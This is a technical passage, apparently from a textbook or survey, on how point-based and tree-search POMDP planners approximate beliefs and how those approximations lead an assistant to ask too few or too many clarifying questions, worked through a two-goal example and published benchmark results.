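Suppose the planner stores only the starting belief, 0.7. Pineau and colleagues recommend setting the initial value to that of receiving the worst reward forever, which is −400 in the example. In the first backup, every action that keeps the task open leads to that −400, so the planner keeps "act for A", which has a value of 1.

In the second backup, "act for A" is the only plan available after an answer, so asking now means acting for A next, whatever the user says. That earns 8.5 if the goal is A and −20 if it is B, an average of −0.05, so acting at once still looks better. More backups do not change the result. The assistant acts for A without asking, although its belief is correct and its model of the user accurately describes how informative the answers are.

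The planner chooses to ask once its set of beliefs also includes 0.93 and 0.29, the two beliefs that can follow an answer. The first round of backups keeps "act for A" at 0.93 and "act for B" at 0.29. In the second round, asking at 0.7 has a value of 4.2 because the planner now has the right plan for each answer.

Three stored beliefs are still not enough for the planner to find the best policy, which asks again after a "B" answer. Once asking again becomes the best plan at 0.29, "act for B" is no longer best at any stored belief, so the planner discards it. The planner then undervalues the second question in later rounds. Adding a fourth belief, 0.07, which follows two "B" answers in a row, keeps "act for B" in the collection, and the planner finds the best policy, worth about 5.8.

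This error pushes the assistant in the opposite direction from QMDP, whose values are an upper bound. A point-based planner that starts with low values computes a lower bound, because leaving out a plan can only reduce the computed value of later steps. It computes the exact value of actions that end the task and never overestimates the value of asking a question. If it rates asking above ending the task, an exact planner would not end the task either, but it might end the task when an exact planner would ask.

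A missing plan can make an assistant act against its own belief. Suppose the planner has stored only the belief 0.7 in A, and the user volunteers a "B" before the assistant does anything. The belief in A falls to 0.29, but the only available plan is still "act for A", with an expected reward of about −11. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to look one step ahead from the current belief before choosing an action. Here, that would make the assistant act for B, with an expected reward of 1.25. It still would not ask again, because the calculation uses the "act for A" plan for everything after the next answer.

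The starting values also matter. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) starts from the values of a fully informed agent to speed up convergence, and stops when the best action at every sampled belief has stayed the same for a fixed number of rounds. Suppose the two-goal planner used this method with 0.7 as its only stored belief. It would choose waiting for the first 44 rounds, while the optimistic starting value of 10 shrank by 5% a round, and would then switch to acting for A. Stopping after ten unchanged rounds would produce an assistant that waits forever. The paper's planner samples a diverse set of beliefs, so this failure need not occur there, but an unchanged action is weak evidence that the values have converged.

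### Choosing which beliefs to store

Pineau and colleagues call their method point-based value iteration (PBVI). It alternates rounds of backups with rounds that add new beliefs. They compare five ways of adding them:

- drawing beliefs at random from the whole space of distributions;
- simulating a random action from each stored belief and adding the belief that results;
- simulating the action that currently looks best, with a random action 10% of the time;
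- simulating every action and keeping the resulting belief farthest from those already stored;
- adding the belief that most reduces an estimate of the planner's error, weighted by the chance of reaching it.

The third method can reinforce an early mistake. In the two-goal example, when the planner has stored only the belief 0.7, the action that looks best is "act for A", which ends the task. The planner simulates asking a question only when it picks that action at random, which happens 2% of the time. Choosing all actions at random would raise this to 20%. The fourth method tries the question every time and, once the planner has also stored the end of the task, adds one of the beliefs that could follow an answer.

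Pineau and colleagues were surprised that, on two of their four test problems, simulating the best-looking action did worse than choosing actions at random. They suggest that the 10% setting may have been poorly tuned. On Tag, the largest problem, the error-based method clearly did best, while drawing beliefs from the whole space brought no improvement even with more than 4,000 beliefs.

*Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2012) presents an algorithm, HSVI, that maintains upper and lower bounds on the value of each belief. HSVI explores forward from the starting belief. At each step it follows the action with the highest upper bound and the observation that contributes most to the remaining gap between the bounds, and it performs backups on the way back. If it followed the action with the highest lower bound instead, further work could only raise that bound,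 so the planner might keep choosing the same action and never discover that another is better.

In the two-goal example, "act for A" has the highest lower bound at first, so a planner that explored by lower bounds would never try asking. The upper bound starts at the fully informed value, so HSVI explores waiting first. But waiting leads back to the same belief, and each update there lowers its upper bound by 5%. After four updates, asking has the highest upper bound and HSVI explores the answers. HSVI uses the same optimistic values that cause QMDP to choose badly, but only to decide what to explore, and it takes the policy it returns from the lower bound.

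Its successor, HSVI2, also starts with a better collection of plans, one for each policy of always taking the same action. In the example these include "act for A" and "act for B", so the first backup at 0.7 gives asking a value of 4.2. Because HSVI adds new vectors to the old ones instead of replacing them, it keeps "act for B".

The beliefs that matter most are those an agent would reach by acting optimally, and in the two-goal example there are only four: 0.7, 0.93, 0.29 and 0.07. An assistant that kept asking regardless could reach infinitely many others. *SARSOP*, by Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, builds on a result that Hsu, Lee and Rong published in 2007: a planner given a suitable set of points covering the beliefs reachable under an optimal policy can find a nearly optimal value in time polynomial in the size of the set. Finding such a set is difficult. Even when a small one exists, computing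 a good approximation without being given it is NP-hard.

Their algorithm, SARSOP, therefore estimates the set as it goes. It chooses actions and observations as HSVI2 does, but searches deeper where it predicts that a belief will raise the value at the initial belief. When the bounds prove an action inferior at some belief, SARSOP deletes the sampled beliefs that follow from it. It also deletes plans that are not best near any sampled belief. Kurniawati and colleagues recognise that a slightly suboptimal action can then take the agent to unsampled beliefs, where the planner's values are poor. To reduce this danger, they delete a plan only if another is at least as good throughout a small neighbourhood of each sampled belief.

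### What the error bound guarantees

Pineau and colleagues prove that a point-based planner's values are close to the true ones if its stored beliefs are close together. For any number of steps, the error is at most

$$\frac{(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest immediate rewards. The spacing δ is the greatest distance from any belief to the nearest stored one, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all hidden states.

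The proof compares the best plan at a belief that is not stored with the plan the planner uses instead, which comes from the nearest stored belief. At that stored belief, the substitute is at least as good as the missing plan, so the loss depends only on how much the plans' values change between the two beliefs. It is at most the distance between the beliefs times the largest possible difference in the plans' rewards, (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ). Summing the discounted losses from successive backups adds a second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

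In the two-goal example, rewards span 30 and the discount factor is 0.95. If the only stored belief gives A a probability of 0.7, the farthest belief is certainty that the goal is B, at a distance of 1.4, and the bound allows an error of 16,800. Two plans can differ in value by at most 600, even in a task that never ends, so the bound provides no information. If the stored probabilities of A are 0.01 apart, the bound is still 120. Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, but their experiments show it can still guide the choice of new beliefs.

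Whether the assistant asks depends on which action scores higher, and even a tight bound on values would not directly determine that. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (Smith and Simmons, 2012) proves that an agent that looks one step ahead using approximate values loses at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest error in those values, a factor of 38 in the example. Acting for A immediately loses 4.8 compared with the best policy, so to rule it out, the guaranteed loss must be below 4.8. Combined with the bound on values, this would require about 95,000 stored beliefs for a problem that needs four.

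HSVI provides a more useful guarantee. From the starting belief, its policy loses at most the gap between its upper and lower bounds there. If the gap at 0.7 is less than 4.8, the assistant won't act for A immediately. It might still waste a step by waiting before it asks, which loses only 0.3. The guaranteed precision applies only to the starting belief, so it doesn't extend to a second user whose goals are equally likely at the outset.

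A planner with such a guarantee can also fail to ask a question that protects against a rare disaster. Suppose a third goal has a probability of 0.001, and acting without asking would lose 1,000 in reward if that goal were the true one. This possibility reduces the expected reward of acting without asking by only 1, so a planner guaranteed to be within 2 of the optimum could never ask, even though its stored belief still gave the third goal the correct probability.

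Adding beliefs does not always improve the policy. In one of Pineau and colleagues' maze problems, performance fell at some points as the planner stored more beliefs. They explain that their theorem bounds the error in the values but does not guarantee that the policy improves steadily.

### Performance when information matters

Point-based planners do much better than QMDP on standard tests in which the agent must gather information before it can succeed. Tiger-grid, Hallway and Hallway2 are mazes in which a robot doesn't know exactly where it is. In Tag, the robot must catch a person who moves away and whom it can see only when they are in the same cell. The table gives the average discounted rewards that Pineau and colleagues report, with the share of runs that reached the goal in brackets where available.

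| Task | QMDP | PBVI | HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger-grid | 0.276 | 2.27 | 2.35 |
| Hallway | 0.265 (51%) | 0.51 (100%) | 0.52 (100%) |
| Hallway2 | 0.109 (22%) | 0.37 (100%) | 0.35 (100%) |
| Tag | −16.62 (19%) | −6.75 (100%) | −6.37 (100%) |

PBVI needed only 32 stored beliefs for Hallway2 and 256 for Tag. On Tag, an exact method that was stopped after 24 hours had planned only a few steps ahead, so it never caught the person and did worse than QMDP.

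Pineau and colleagues also simulated a robot that searches a nursing home for a patient to deliver a message, with a penalty of 100 for delivering it in the wrong place. The PBVI robot checked a side room, left once it was fairly sure that the room was empty, and found the patient at the end of a corridor. In a similar run, the QMDP robot stopped at a junction with its probability for the patient's location spread evenly over three directions. It stayed there until the run ended, just as the two-goal assistant waits endlessly.

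Smith and Simmons's RockSample problem is closer to the choice between asking and acting. A rover earns 10 for sampling a valuable rock and loses 10 for sampling a worthless one. It can first check a rock with a sensor that becomes less accurate with distance. Checking has no penalty except delay. In a version with 257 states, HSVI earned 18.0 and PBVI 17.1.

In a version with 12,545 states, the original HSVI earned a reward of 15.1 after nearly three hours. HSVI2 passed that level in about six seconds, and in tests by Kurniawati and colleagues, both HSVI2 and SARSOP reached 21.27. All these planners use the same model and an exact belief, so the original HSVI earned over a quarter less than its successors only because its search had not got far enough.

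Kurniawati and colleagues tested SARSOP on several robot tasks with hidden information. In one, an underwater vehicle can find its position only along the top and bottom edges of a map, and must do so before passing between rocks. Planners that assume full knowledge tend to skip this detour and take the direct route. SARSOP reached a reward of 723 in 72 seconds, while HSVI2 took 720 seconds to reach about the same reward. In another task, a robot must cross a map without knowing which bridges are usable. SARSOP reached a reward of 1.58 million in 90 minutes, while HSVI2 had reached 1.43 million after two hours.

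None of these tests involves a hidden human goal. *Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs* (2026) is closer to communication with people, since it uses both QMDP and SARSOP to decide when to announce a revised completion time. For SARSOP, it separates the visible part of the state from the hidden part, which makes planning more efficient. Assistance problems have the same structure when the world is visible and only the person's goal is hidden.

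### The cooking game

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) tested point-based planning on an assistance game in which a human and a robot prepare a meal together. At each step, each prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. The hidden state is the recipe the human wants, which only she knows. The robot initially considers all recipes equally likely. Both receive a reward of 1 if they prepare the right recipe and 0 otherwise.

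The reduction to a POMDP is difficult to solve because the coordinator has so many actions. At every step, it chooses an action for the robot and a rule that gives the human an action for each possible recipe. With four ingredients and four recipes, the human has five possible actions, so there are 5⁴ = 625 rules. The robot also has five actions, so the coordinator has 5 × 625 = 3,125 choices at every step.

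Malik and colleagues avoid listing these rules. When the planner evaluates a robot plan, it already knows how the robot would respond to each human action. The human knows the recipe, so the planner can work out her best action for each recipe directly from the alpha-vectors. This changes the calculation of a plan's vector to

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s,a^H,a^R,s')\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

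Here σ is the robot's plan, which starts with its action a^R, and v(a^H) is the plan it follows after seeing the human take action a^H. The state s includes both the world and the recipe. The planner now chooses only among the robot's actions, so it has 5 options instead of 3,125. Malik and colleagues prove that this change preserves the optimal policy and reduces the time and memory for each step by a factor equal to the number of human rules. The change also works for a human who makes mistakes, if her choice depends on how valuable each action is to her. The planner then averages over her likely actions instead of taking the maximum.

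They first compared exact solvers in games with two ingredients. The standard solver took 4.4 seconds for two recipes and 395 seconds for three, and ran out of memory for four or more. The solver with the modified update took 0.11 seconds for three recipes and 0.31 seconds for six. With three ingredients, the standard solver had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

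The approximate planners ran for a fixed time or number of simulations, so here the comparison is in reward.

| Planner and limit | Game | Standard | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBVI, one hour | 3 or 4 ingredients | 0.9025 | 0.9025 |
| PBVI, one hour | 5 ingredients | 0 | 0.9025 |
| PBVI, one hour | 4 recipes | 0.451 | 0.679 |
| POMCP, 30,000 samples | 4 ingredients, 4 recipes | 0.429 | 0.631 |

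POMCP plans by searching a tree of sampled futures. The maximum value is 0.9025, which is a reward of 1 discounted over two steps at a factor of 0.95. The modified PBVI also reached this maximum with six and seven ingredients. The two POMCP results varied a lot, by about 0.18 for the standard version and 0.22 for the modified one, so the difference between them is less certain. A third method, designed for teams whose members can observe one another, scored 0.511 in the same game.

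With five ingredients, the standard version of PBVI scored 0, while the other version reached the maximum. Both had an hour to plan for the same game and approximated the value of uncertainty in the same way, so the whole loss comes from the number of actions. The standard planner scored 0 because it found no plan for completing the meal, so its score is not evidence that it was too confident about the recipe.

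With four recipes, the causes of the loss are harder to separate. Reducing the number of actions raised the score by about 0.23. If the maximum is again 0.9025, the score is still 0.22 short, so roughly half the loss remains after the number of actions is reduced. The rest could come from gaps between the stored beliefs or from the one-hour limit, and the experiment does not distinguish these. It can't come from the robot skipping a question, because the game has no question for it to ask.

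The two causes also overlap, because the human's rules determine what her actions reveal. In one game where she wants either a sandwich or soup, a human who ignores the robot may choose an ingredient that both recipes need, leaving the robot unsure which she wants. In the optimal solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing makes no progress on the meal but tells the robot her choice. A planner that cannot search through enough rules may miss this signal and leave the robot more uncertain than necessary.

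Malik and colleagues then varied how the human behaved in a task with three ingredients and four recipes. They averaged the results over robots trained with different models of her. When she signalled in this way, she and the robot prepared the right recipe 94% of the time, or 91% if she also made some random mistakes. When she ignored the robot's need to learn, they succeeded 70% of the time, or 41% if she also made random mistakes.

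In a pilot study, 12 people each worked with a robot that expected such signals and with one that did not. Success rates were similar with two to four recipes, but with five recipes the robot that expected signals did significantly better. Ten of the 12 preferred it. Many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

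## Tree search with sampled goals

A point-based planner must choose which beliefs to store before it can estimate the value of asking a question. Tree search avoids that choice by planning again from the assistant's current belief at every step. It samples a possible goal from that belief, simulates how a person with that goal would respond to the assistant's actions, and repeats this many times. Simulations with the same actions and answers reach the same node in the search tree, and their sampled goals together represent the belief the assistant would then hold. Because the method only needs to sample goals, it can run even when there are too many to list.

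Its weakness is that some of these groups are very small. When a group contains only one goal, the search plans from there on as if the assistant knew that goal.

### How POMCP searches

The standard algorithm of this kind is POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), which Silver and Veness introduced in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* in 2010. Its tree has a node for each history of actions and observations that the search has reached. For each node it keeps a count of visits N and an average return V. A single simulation works as follows:

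1. The planner draws a hidden state, here the person's goal, from the current belief.
2. At each history h already in the tree, it takes the action a with the highest value of

$$V(ha) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}}$$

3. A simulator produces the reward, the next state and an observation, and the observation determines which branch the simulation follows.
4. When the simulation reaches a history that is not in the tree, the planner adds a node for it and finishes with a simple fixed policy, called a rollout.
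5. The planner adds the reward that followed each action to that action's average.

The second term in the formula is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its size. When time runs out, the assistant takes the action with the highest average. It then receives a real observation, keeps the matching branch and discards the rest of the tree.

The simulated assistant chooses its actions from the history alone, so it has to take the same action for every goal that could have produced that history. This is why POMCP can estimate a question's value correctly. Suppose 1,000 simulations of the two-goal example begin by asking. About 640 of them receive the answer "A", and the sampled goal is A in about 595 of those, or 93%. Acting for A after that answer averages about 7.9, which matches the value from Bayes' rule.

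Silver and Veness prove that these averages converge to the optimal values when the horizon is finite and the starting belief is correct. Their error shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, as *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) notes, so halving it takes four times as many simulations. In the two-goal example, suppose the planner compares acting for A immediately with asking once and following the answer. Acting immediately is worth 3.2 less, but it has the higher average about 29% of the time with ten simulations of each plan, and about 3% of the time with a hundred of each.

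A second reason a short search undervalues questions is that the average for asking includes every follow-up the search has tried, even the bad ones. If the first simulations after a question act for A, act for B and stop equally often, asking returns an average of about −4.2, compared with 0 for stopping immediately. The search has to keep trying the question before the good follow-ups dominate the average. Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016) point out in *DESPOT* that POMCP can be too greedy in this respect and that its worst-case running time is extremely poor.

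POMCP can handle very large problems. On the version of RockSample with about 12,500 states, it scored 20.7 with one second of planning per action, close to the 21.4 of the point-based planner SARSOP. On a version with over seven million states, which was too large for the other planners in the comparison, it scored 15.3, while simulation without a tree scored 7.6.

### Planning on a fixed set of scenarios

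POMCP draws a new goal for every simulation. Ye and colleagues' planner, DESPOT, draws a fixed set of K scenarios before searching. Each scenario consists of a hidden state and a sequence of random numbers that determine every later chance event, so any series of actions has exactly one outcome in that scenario. In the two-goal example, the goal might be A in one scenario, with the user's first answer correct and the second wrong.

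The tree includes every action but only the observations that occur in at least one scenario. With five actions, a thousand possible replies and a search three steps deep, a full tree would have on the order of 10¹¹ nodes. DESPOT's tree has on the order of 60,000 with 500 scenarios, the number Ye and colleagues usually use. The planner explores this smaller tree using upper and lower bounds, much as HSVI does, and looks for the policy with the highest average return over the scenarios.

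All the scenarios share one tree, so a policy has to take the same action in every scenario with the same history. Ye and colleagues contrast this with hindsight optimization, which solves each scenario separately and averages the results. That method plans as if the hidden state and future chance outcomes were known, so it overestimates what the assistant can achieve.

DESPOT outperformed POMCP when Ye and colleagues ran both with one second per action. On the largest RockSample problem, DESPOT scored 18.6 and POMCP scored 12.2. In Laser Tag, where a robot has to find its own position and catch a target, DESPOT scored −8.5 and POMCP scored −19.6.

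Neither planner has HSVI's guarantee. Ross and colleagues explain that when a planner samples observations, its upper and lower bounds may become invalid as it passes them up the tree, so it cannot safely use them to rule out an action. DESPOT's bounds apply only to the scenarios it has drawn, so a narrow gap between the bounds does not mean that those scenarios represent the belief well.

### Errors from too few samples

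Suppose a planner draws a few goals from the correct belief and finds the best action for exactly those goals. On average, it will underestimate the value of learning the true goal.

In the two-goal example, an assistant that knew the goal would earn 10, while the best immediate action is worth 1, so perfect information is worth 9. A planner that samples one goal treats it as certain and expects 10 from acting on it immediately, so it estimates that perfect information is worth 0.

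If the planner samples two goals, they match with probability 0.58 (0.7² + 0.3²), in which case the estimated value of information is again 0. If they differ, acting for either goal averages −5, so the best immediate choice is to stop, and information appears to be worth 10. The average estimate is 0.42 × 10 = 4.2. Three samples all match with probability 0.37. Otherwise they split two to one, and acting for the majority goal averages (10 + 10 − 20)/3 = 0, the same as stopping, so information again appears to be worth 10. The average estimate is 0.63 × 10 = 6.3.

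The error always has this direction because the planner chooses the action that happens to suit its sample. For K goals g₁ to g_K drawn from the belief,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} R(g_i,a)\right] \;\ge\; \max_a \, \mathbb{E}\big[R(g,a)\big]$$

The left side is the planner's average estimate of what it can earn by acting now, and the right side is the true value. The estimate of what a fully informed assistant would earn doesn't have this upward bias, because it doesn't involve choosing an action after seeing the whole sample. The estimated value of perfect information, which is the second estimate minus the first, is therefore too low on average.

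Sampling too few goals can make an assistant skip a question. Suppose the assistant may ask only once, and the planner knows exactly how reliable the answers are. With ten sampled goals, the assistant acts for A without asking whenever at least nine of them are A, which happens about 15% of the time. With a hundred sampled goals, it acts for A without asking in less than one in a thousand decisions.

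The opposite error occurs after a question, when the sampled goals are split among the possible answers. Suppose the user answers "A" or "B" at random, so the answer is worthless. With two scenarios, the goals differ 42% of the time, and in half of those cases the simulated users also give different answers. Each answer is then paired with only one goal, so the planner treats the answer as revealing what the user wants. On average, the planner values the worthless answer at 0.42 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.1.

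| Sampled goals | Estimated value of perfect information | Estimated value of a random "A" or "B" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| Exact | 9 | 0 |

Both errors fade if the user has only two possible replies. If the user can reply in so many ways that no two simulations produce the same reply, the second error grows instead. Each reply is then paired with only one sampled goal, so the planner values a worthless reply as highly as perfect information. Its estimate rises towards 9 as it draws more samples.

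### Regularization in DESPOT

Ye and colleagues call this kind of error overfitting and demonstrate it with a small test. An adventurer stands at one end of a row of five cells, with a treasure at the other end. Every move has a 50% chance of wrecking the adventurer's vehicle, which subtracts 10 from the score and ends the task. A sensor reports the treasure's value correctly 70% of the time. The best policy is to stay put.

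Ye and colleagues built 1,000 trees of 500 scenarios each. Every tree recommended staying when the treasure had two possible values, but about half recommended driving off when it had fifty. The sensor provides no information about damage to the vehicle, but splitting the scenarios among fifty possible readings leaves only a handful in each branch. In some branches the vehicle happens to survive, so the planner finds a policy that drives on only after the corresponding readings.

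DESPOT's remedy is to subtract a penalty for complicated policies. It maximises

$$\hat{V}_\pi - \lambda\,|\pi|$$

where the first term is the policy's average return over the scenarios, |π| is the number of decision points in the policy, and λ is a constant that the designer tunes. At the edge of the policy the assistant follows a default policy, which adds nothing to the size. In the version with fifty values, the penalty raised the average return from −6.06 to 0, the best possible. It also raised the score from 270 to 318 in a partially observable version of Pac-Man with 1,024 possible observations. In RockSample, which has only three, tuning set λ to zero.

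The penalty can also remove a useful question, because asking adds decision points. Suppose the default in the two-goal example is to act for A. Acting immediately then has size 0 and a value of 1. Asking once and acting for B after the answer "B" has size 2 and a value of 4.2, so any λ above about 1.6 makes the assistant act without asking. If the default is to stop, asking once and acting for A only after the answer "A" has size 2 and a value of 3.8, so any λ above about 1.9 makes the assistant stop without asking.

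An assistant that regularizes too strongly therefore falls back on its default, so whether that default is harmless matters for safety. The threshold also depends on how many forms the answer can take. If the same information came in fifty wordings, 25 for each goal, an assistant that acts for A by default would need 26 decision points to use it. A λ of about 0.12 would then stop the assistant from asking the question. Ye and colleagues chose λ from the values 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, so the wrong choice from that list could have this effect.

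They prove that a number of scenarios roughly proportional to the size of a good policy is enough to do nearly as well as that policy. This is encouraging for assistance, because a short exchange of questions and answers is a small policy. However, the bound also depends, though only logarithmically, on the number of possible observations, so it doesn't apply when observations are continuous.

### When every observation is unique

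A joystick position, a gaze direction or a recording of speech is continuous, so a simulator will almost never produce exactly the same one twice. Ordinary POMCP therefore creates a new branch in every simulation, and its tree never gets deeper than one step. POMCP-DPW adds progressive widening, which lets the tree grow deeper by limiting the number of observations that can follow an action to kN^α, where N is the number of times the search has tried the action and k and α are constants. Once the search reaches the limit, it reuses an earlier observation, together with a hidden state stored under it.

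*Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2017) showed that the deeper tree does not solve the problem. The simulator produces each observation only once, so the planner stores only one hidden state at that observation's node. Every later simulation that passes through the node continues from the same state. If that state includes goal B, the search learns to choose actions that serve B there and estimates that they will succeed.

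Every node after the first action is therefore just another name for a fully known state. Only the root still represents uncertainty, so the search solves a problem in which the assistant learns everything after one step. That is the QMDP assumption. Sunberg and Kochenderfer prove that after n simulations,

$$\big|\hat{Q}(b,a) - Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}(b,a)\big| \;\le\; \frac{C}{n^{1/(10\,d_{\max}-7)}}$$

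Here the first quantity is the planner's estimate, the second is the QMDP value, d_max is the depth of the search and C is a constant. The bound holds with a probability that approaches one very quickly as n grows. More computation therefore brings the planner's estimates closer to the QMDP values, which are wrong.

The convergence theorem covers a modified version of POMCP-DPW that uses a different exploration bonus, extends each simulation to full depth without a rollout, picks earlier observations by a fixed rule instead of at random, and varies its constants with depth. For the original algorithm, Sunberg and Kochenderfer prove only that every later node holds a single state. They expect POMCP-DPW and DESPOT to behave similarly, because DESPOT also keeps two states together only if they produced exactly the same observation.

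The theorem also does not imply fast convergence. For a search ten steps deep, the exponent is 1/93, so halving the bound would take about 10²⁸ times as many simulations. Experiments provide the evidence that real planners behave this way within a second.

In the two-goal example, the result depends on what the assistant observes when it waits. Suppose the user replies aloud, and a camera produces a new image at every step, but the images contain no information about the goal. Every action that keeps the task open then leads to nodes with a single goal, so the search converges to the QMDP scores and the assistant waits forever. Without the camera, waiting produces no observation, and the sampled goals stay in the same node. The assistant then asks, but it expects a single reply to reveal the goal. It therefore asks more questions than the best policy would, as the QMDP assistant did when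 waiting had a penalty.

The theorem does not strictly apply to written replies, because they are not continuous. With unlimited simulations, a simulator would produce every sentence many times. But a planner that runs a few thousand simulations may never generate the same long sentence twice, and until a sentence repeats, each node after it contains only one goal.

### Weighted particles

Sunberg and Kochenderfer fix the problem by using each simulated observation as evidence about every sampled state, including the states that did not produce it. They weight each state by the probability of the observation in that state. Suppose ten sampled goals consist of seven A's and three B's, and the simulated user gives a reply that is 85% likely under B and 15% likely under A. The A's have a total weight of 1.05 and the B's a total of 2.55. The probability of A after the reply is therefore 0.29,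 the same as in the exact calculation, even if no other simulation produces that reply.

They propose two planners that use weights. POMCPOW simulates one state at a time, as POMCP does. When a simulation reaches a branch, it adds its own state there with the appropriate weight, then continues from a state drawn from all those stored at the branch. Frequently visited nodes build up detailed beliefs, but new nodes still start with one state. PFT-DPW moves a whole set of particles through the tree together, so even a new node has a full set. Each step therefore takes more computation, and the designer has to fix the number of particles in advance. Twenty particles worked well in all their experiments.

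The weights require a formula for the probability of each observation, whereas POMCP needs only a simulator. An assistant therefore needs a model that can both imitate what a person might say and give the probability that a person with a different goal would have said the same thing. Sunberg and Kochenderfer say that the standard particle filters used to track beliefs in robotics already need such a formula, and that an approximate one may be enough.

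*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a planner that makes this comparison for spoken or written preferences. Its household assistant samples hypotheses about what the user prefers. For each hypothesis, a language model simulates a user with those preferences and predicts the answer to a possible question. The assistant then rescores the hypotheses and evaluates its options under the updated belief, so a predicted answer does not automatically single out the hypothesis that produced it.

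### Tests with costly and free information

Sunberg and Kochenderfer compared the planners on several simulated tasks, with one second of planning per step. In Light Dark, an agent on a line doesn't know its position and has to stop at zero. Stopping there earns 100, stopping anywhere else loses 100, and each earlier step loses 1. The agent can measure its position accurately only near position 10, so it should usually go there first. In Sub Hunt, a submarine searches for an enemy. Active sonar finds the enemy at any distance but also alerts it, which reduces the chance of a hit to 60%. In the third task, a car has to change lanes three times among drivers whose habits, such as aggressiveness, it can't observe directly. The table gives average rewards, taken over 1,000 runs for the first two tasks.

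| Planner | Light Dark | Sub Hunt | Lane changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | 56.1 | 69.2 | 30.9 |
| PFT-DPW | 57.2 | 77.4 | 21.4 |
| QMDP | −6.4 | 28.0 | – |
| POMCP-DPW | −7.3 | 28.3 | 29.6 |
| DESPOT | −6.8 | 26.8 | 36.0 |
| POMCP, observations grouped | 61.1 | 28.0 | – |
| DESPOT, observations grouped | 54.2 | 27.4 | – |

In the first two tasks, where the agent must give up some reward to gather information, POMCP-DPW and DESPOT score almost the same as QMDP. This is strong evidence that the theorem describes what these planners do in practice. All the planners had the same model, and a separate particle filter tracked the real belief, so differences in their scores come from the beliefs inside the search.

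POMCP-DPW fails in Light Dark mostly because it doesn't gather information. In the example run that Sunberg and Kochenderfer show, it heads for the goal without visiting the light and then never becomes certain enough of its position to stop. Like the two-goal assistant that waits, it avoids the large penalty but doesn't finish the task.

Grouping similar observations is a simpler remedy, since it lets simulations share branches again. It gave the best score of all in Light Dark, where an observation is a single number, but it worked only for some group sizes. In Sub Hunt, where an observation consists of eight numbers, none of the group sizes that Sunberg and Kochenderfer tried worked. A designer could group a user's replies into "wants A" and "wants B" in the same way, but this would be harder if the replies differed in many important ways.

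Of the three tasks, lane changing is the closest to planning around a person's hidden traits, and DESPOT scored highest on it. The car learns about other drivers by watching them, much as the robot arm learned from the joystick, so it has little reason to act just to gain information. Sunberg and Kochenderfer conclude that a deep and well-guided search matters more in this task than detailed beliefs. PFT-DPW, which had the most detailed beliefs in new nodes, scored lowest.

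*Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (Lim, Becker and colleagues, 2022) later repeated two of these tests with newer planners. In Light Dark, QMDP scored 3.3, POMCPOW scored 60.6, and AdaOPS, which merges similar observation branches, scored 61.7. A hand-written policy that goes to the light and then jumps ten places to the goal scored 62.0, so POMCPOW and AdaOPS had little room to improve. In Sub Hunt, the paper's own planner, Sparse-PFT, a simpler relative of PFT-DPW, scored 86.0, compared with 73.5 for POMCPOW and 28.0 for QMDP.

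Weighting did not completely remove overconfidence. When Lim and colleagues increased POMCPOW's planning time in Light Dark from 0.03 to 0.1 seconds, its score fell. They interpret the drop as growing confidence in a poor plan and suggest that nodes with a single particle may be responsible. They did not test that explanation separately, but it fits POMCPOW's design, which starts each new node with one state.

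### What the guarantees require

Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg (2019) gave the first proof that weighting can work, in *Sparse Tree Search Optimality Guarantees in POMDPs with Continuous Observation Spaces*. Their algorithm expands every branch of a sampled tree and comes as close to the optimum as desired if it has enough particles, but it is too slow for anything except toy problems. Lim and colleagues later extended the result to a general method that replaces each belief with a set of C weighted particles and treats that set as a fully visible state. Any good planner for fully visible states can then solve the new problem.

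They prove that the optimal values of the original problem and the particle version are close with probability at least

$$1 - O\!\left(C^{D} e^{-tC}\right)$$

Here D is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and t depends on the problem and the desired accuracy. The exponential term shrinks as the number of particles grows. The factor C^D appears because the estimates must be accurate at every node of a tree that widens with each step, so a longer horizon requires more particles.

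Their theorem also gives a formula for a sufficient number of particles. In the two-goal example, the estimates must be within about 2.4 of the true values to rule out acting for A immediately. For 95% confidence and a search three steps deep, the formula requires about 50 billion particles. Even if we account for the fact that total reward in such a short task never goes far beyond ±20, it requires roughly 100 million. The experiments needed far fewer. Sparse-PFT stopped improving with fewer than ten particles in Light Dark and Sub Hunt, although it continued to benefit from more in three other tasks. The theorem therefore supports using weights but gives no practical guide to how many particles an assistant needs.

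The bound depends on how many times more likely a sequence of observations can be under one hidden state than on average. It does not depend directly on the number of hidden states, so a long list of possible goals does not by itself require more particles. Rare goals can require many more, however. If a goal has probability p and the person's behaviour could identify it clearly, the ratio can be as high as 1/p, and one term in the required number of particles grows with the square of the ratio. The third goal in the discussion of point-based planners, for example, had a probability of 0.001 and a loss of 1,000 if the assistant acted without asking. A set of 500 scenarios contains no example of that goal 61% of the time, and the planner then leaves this loss out of its estimate of the value of acting.

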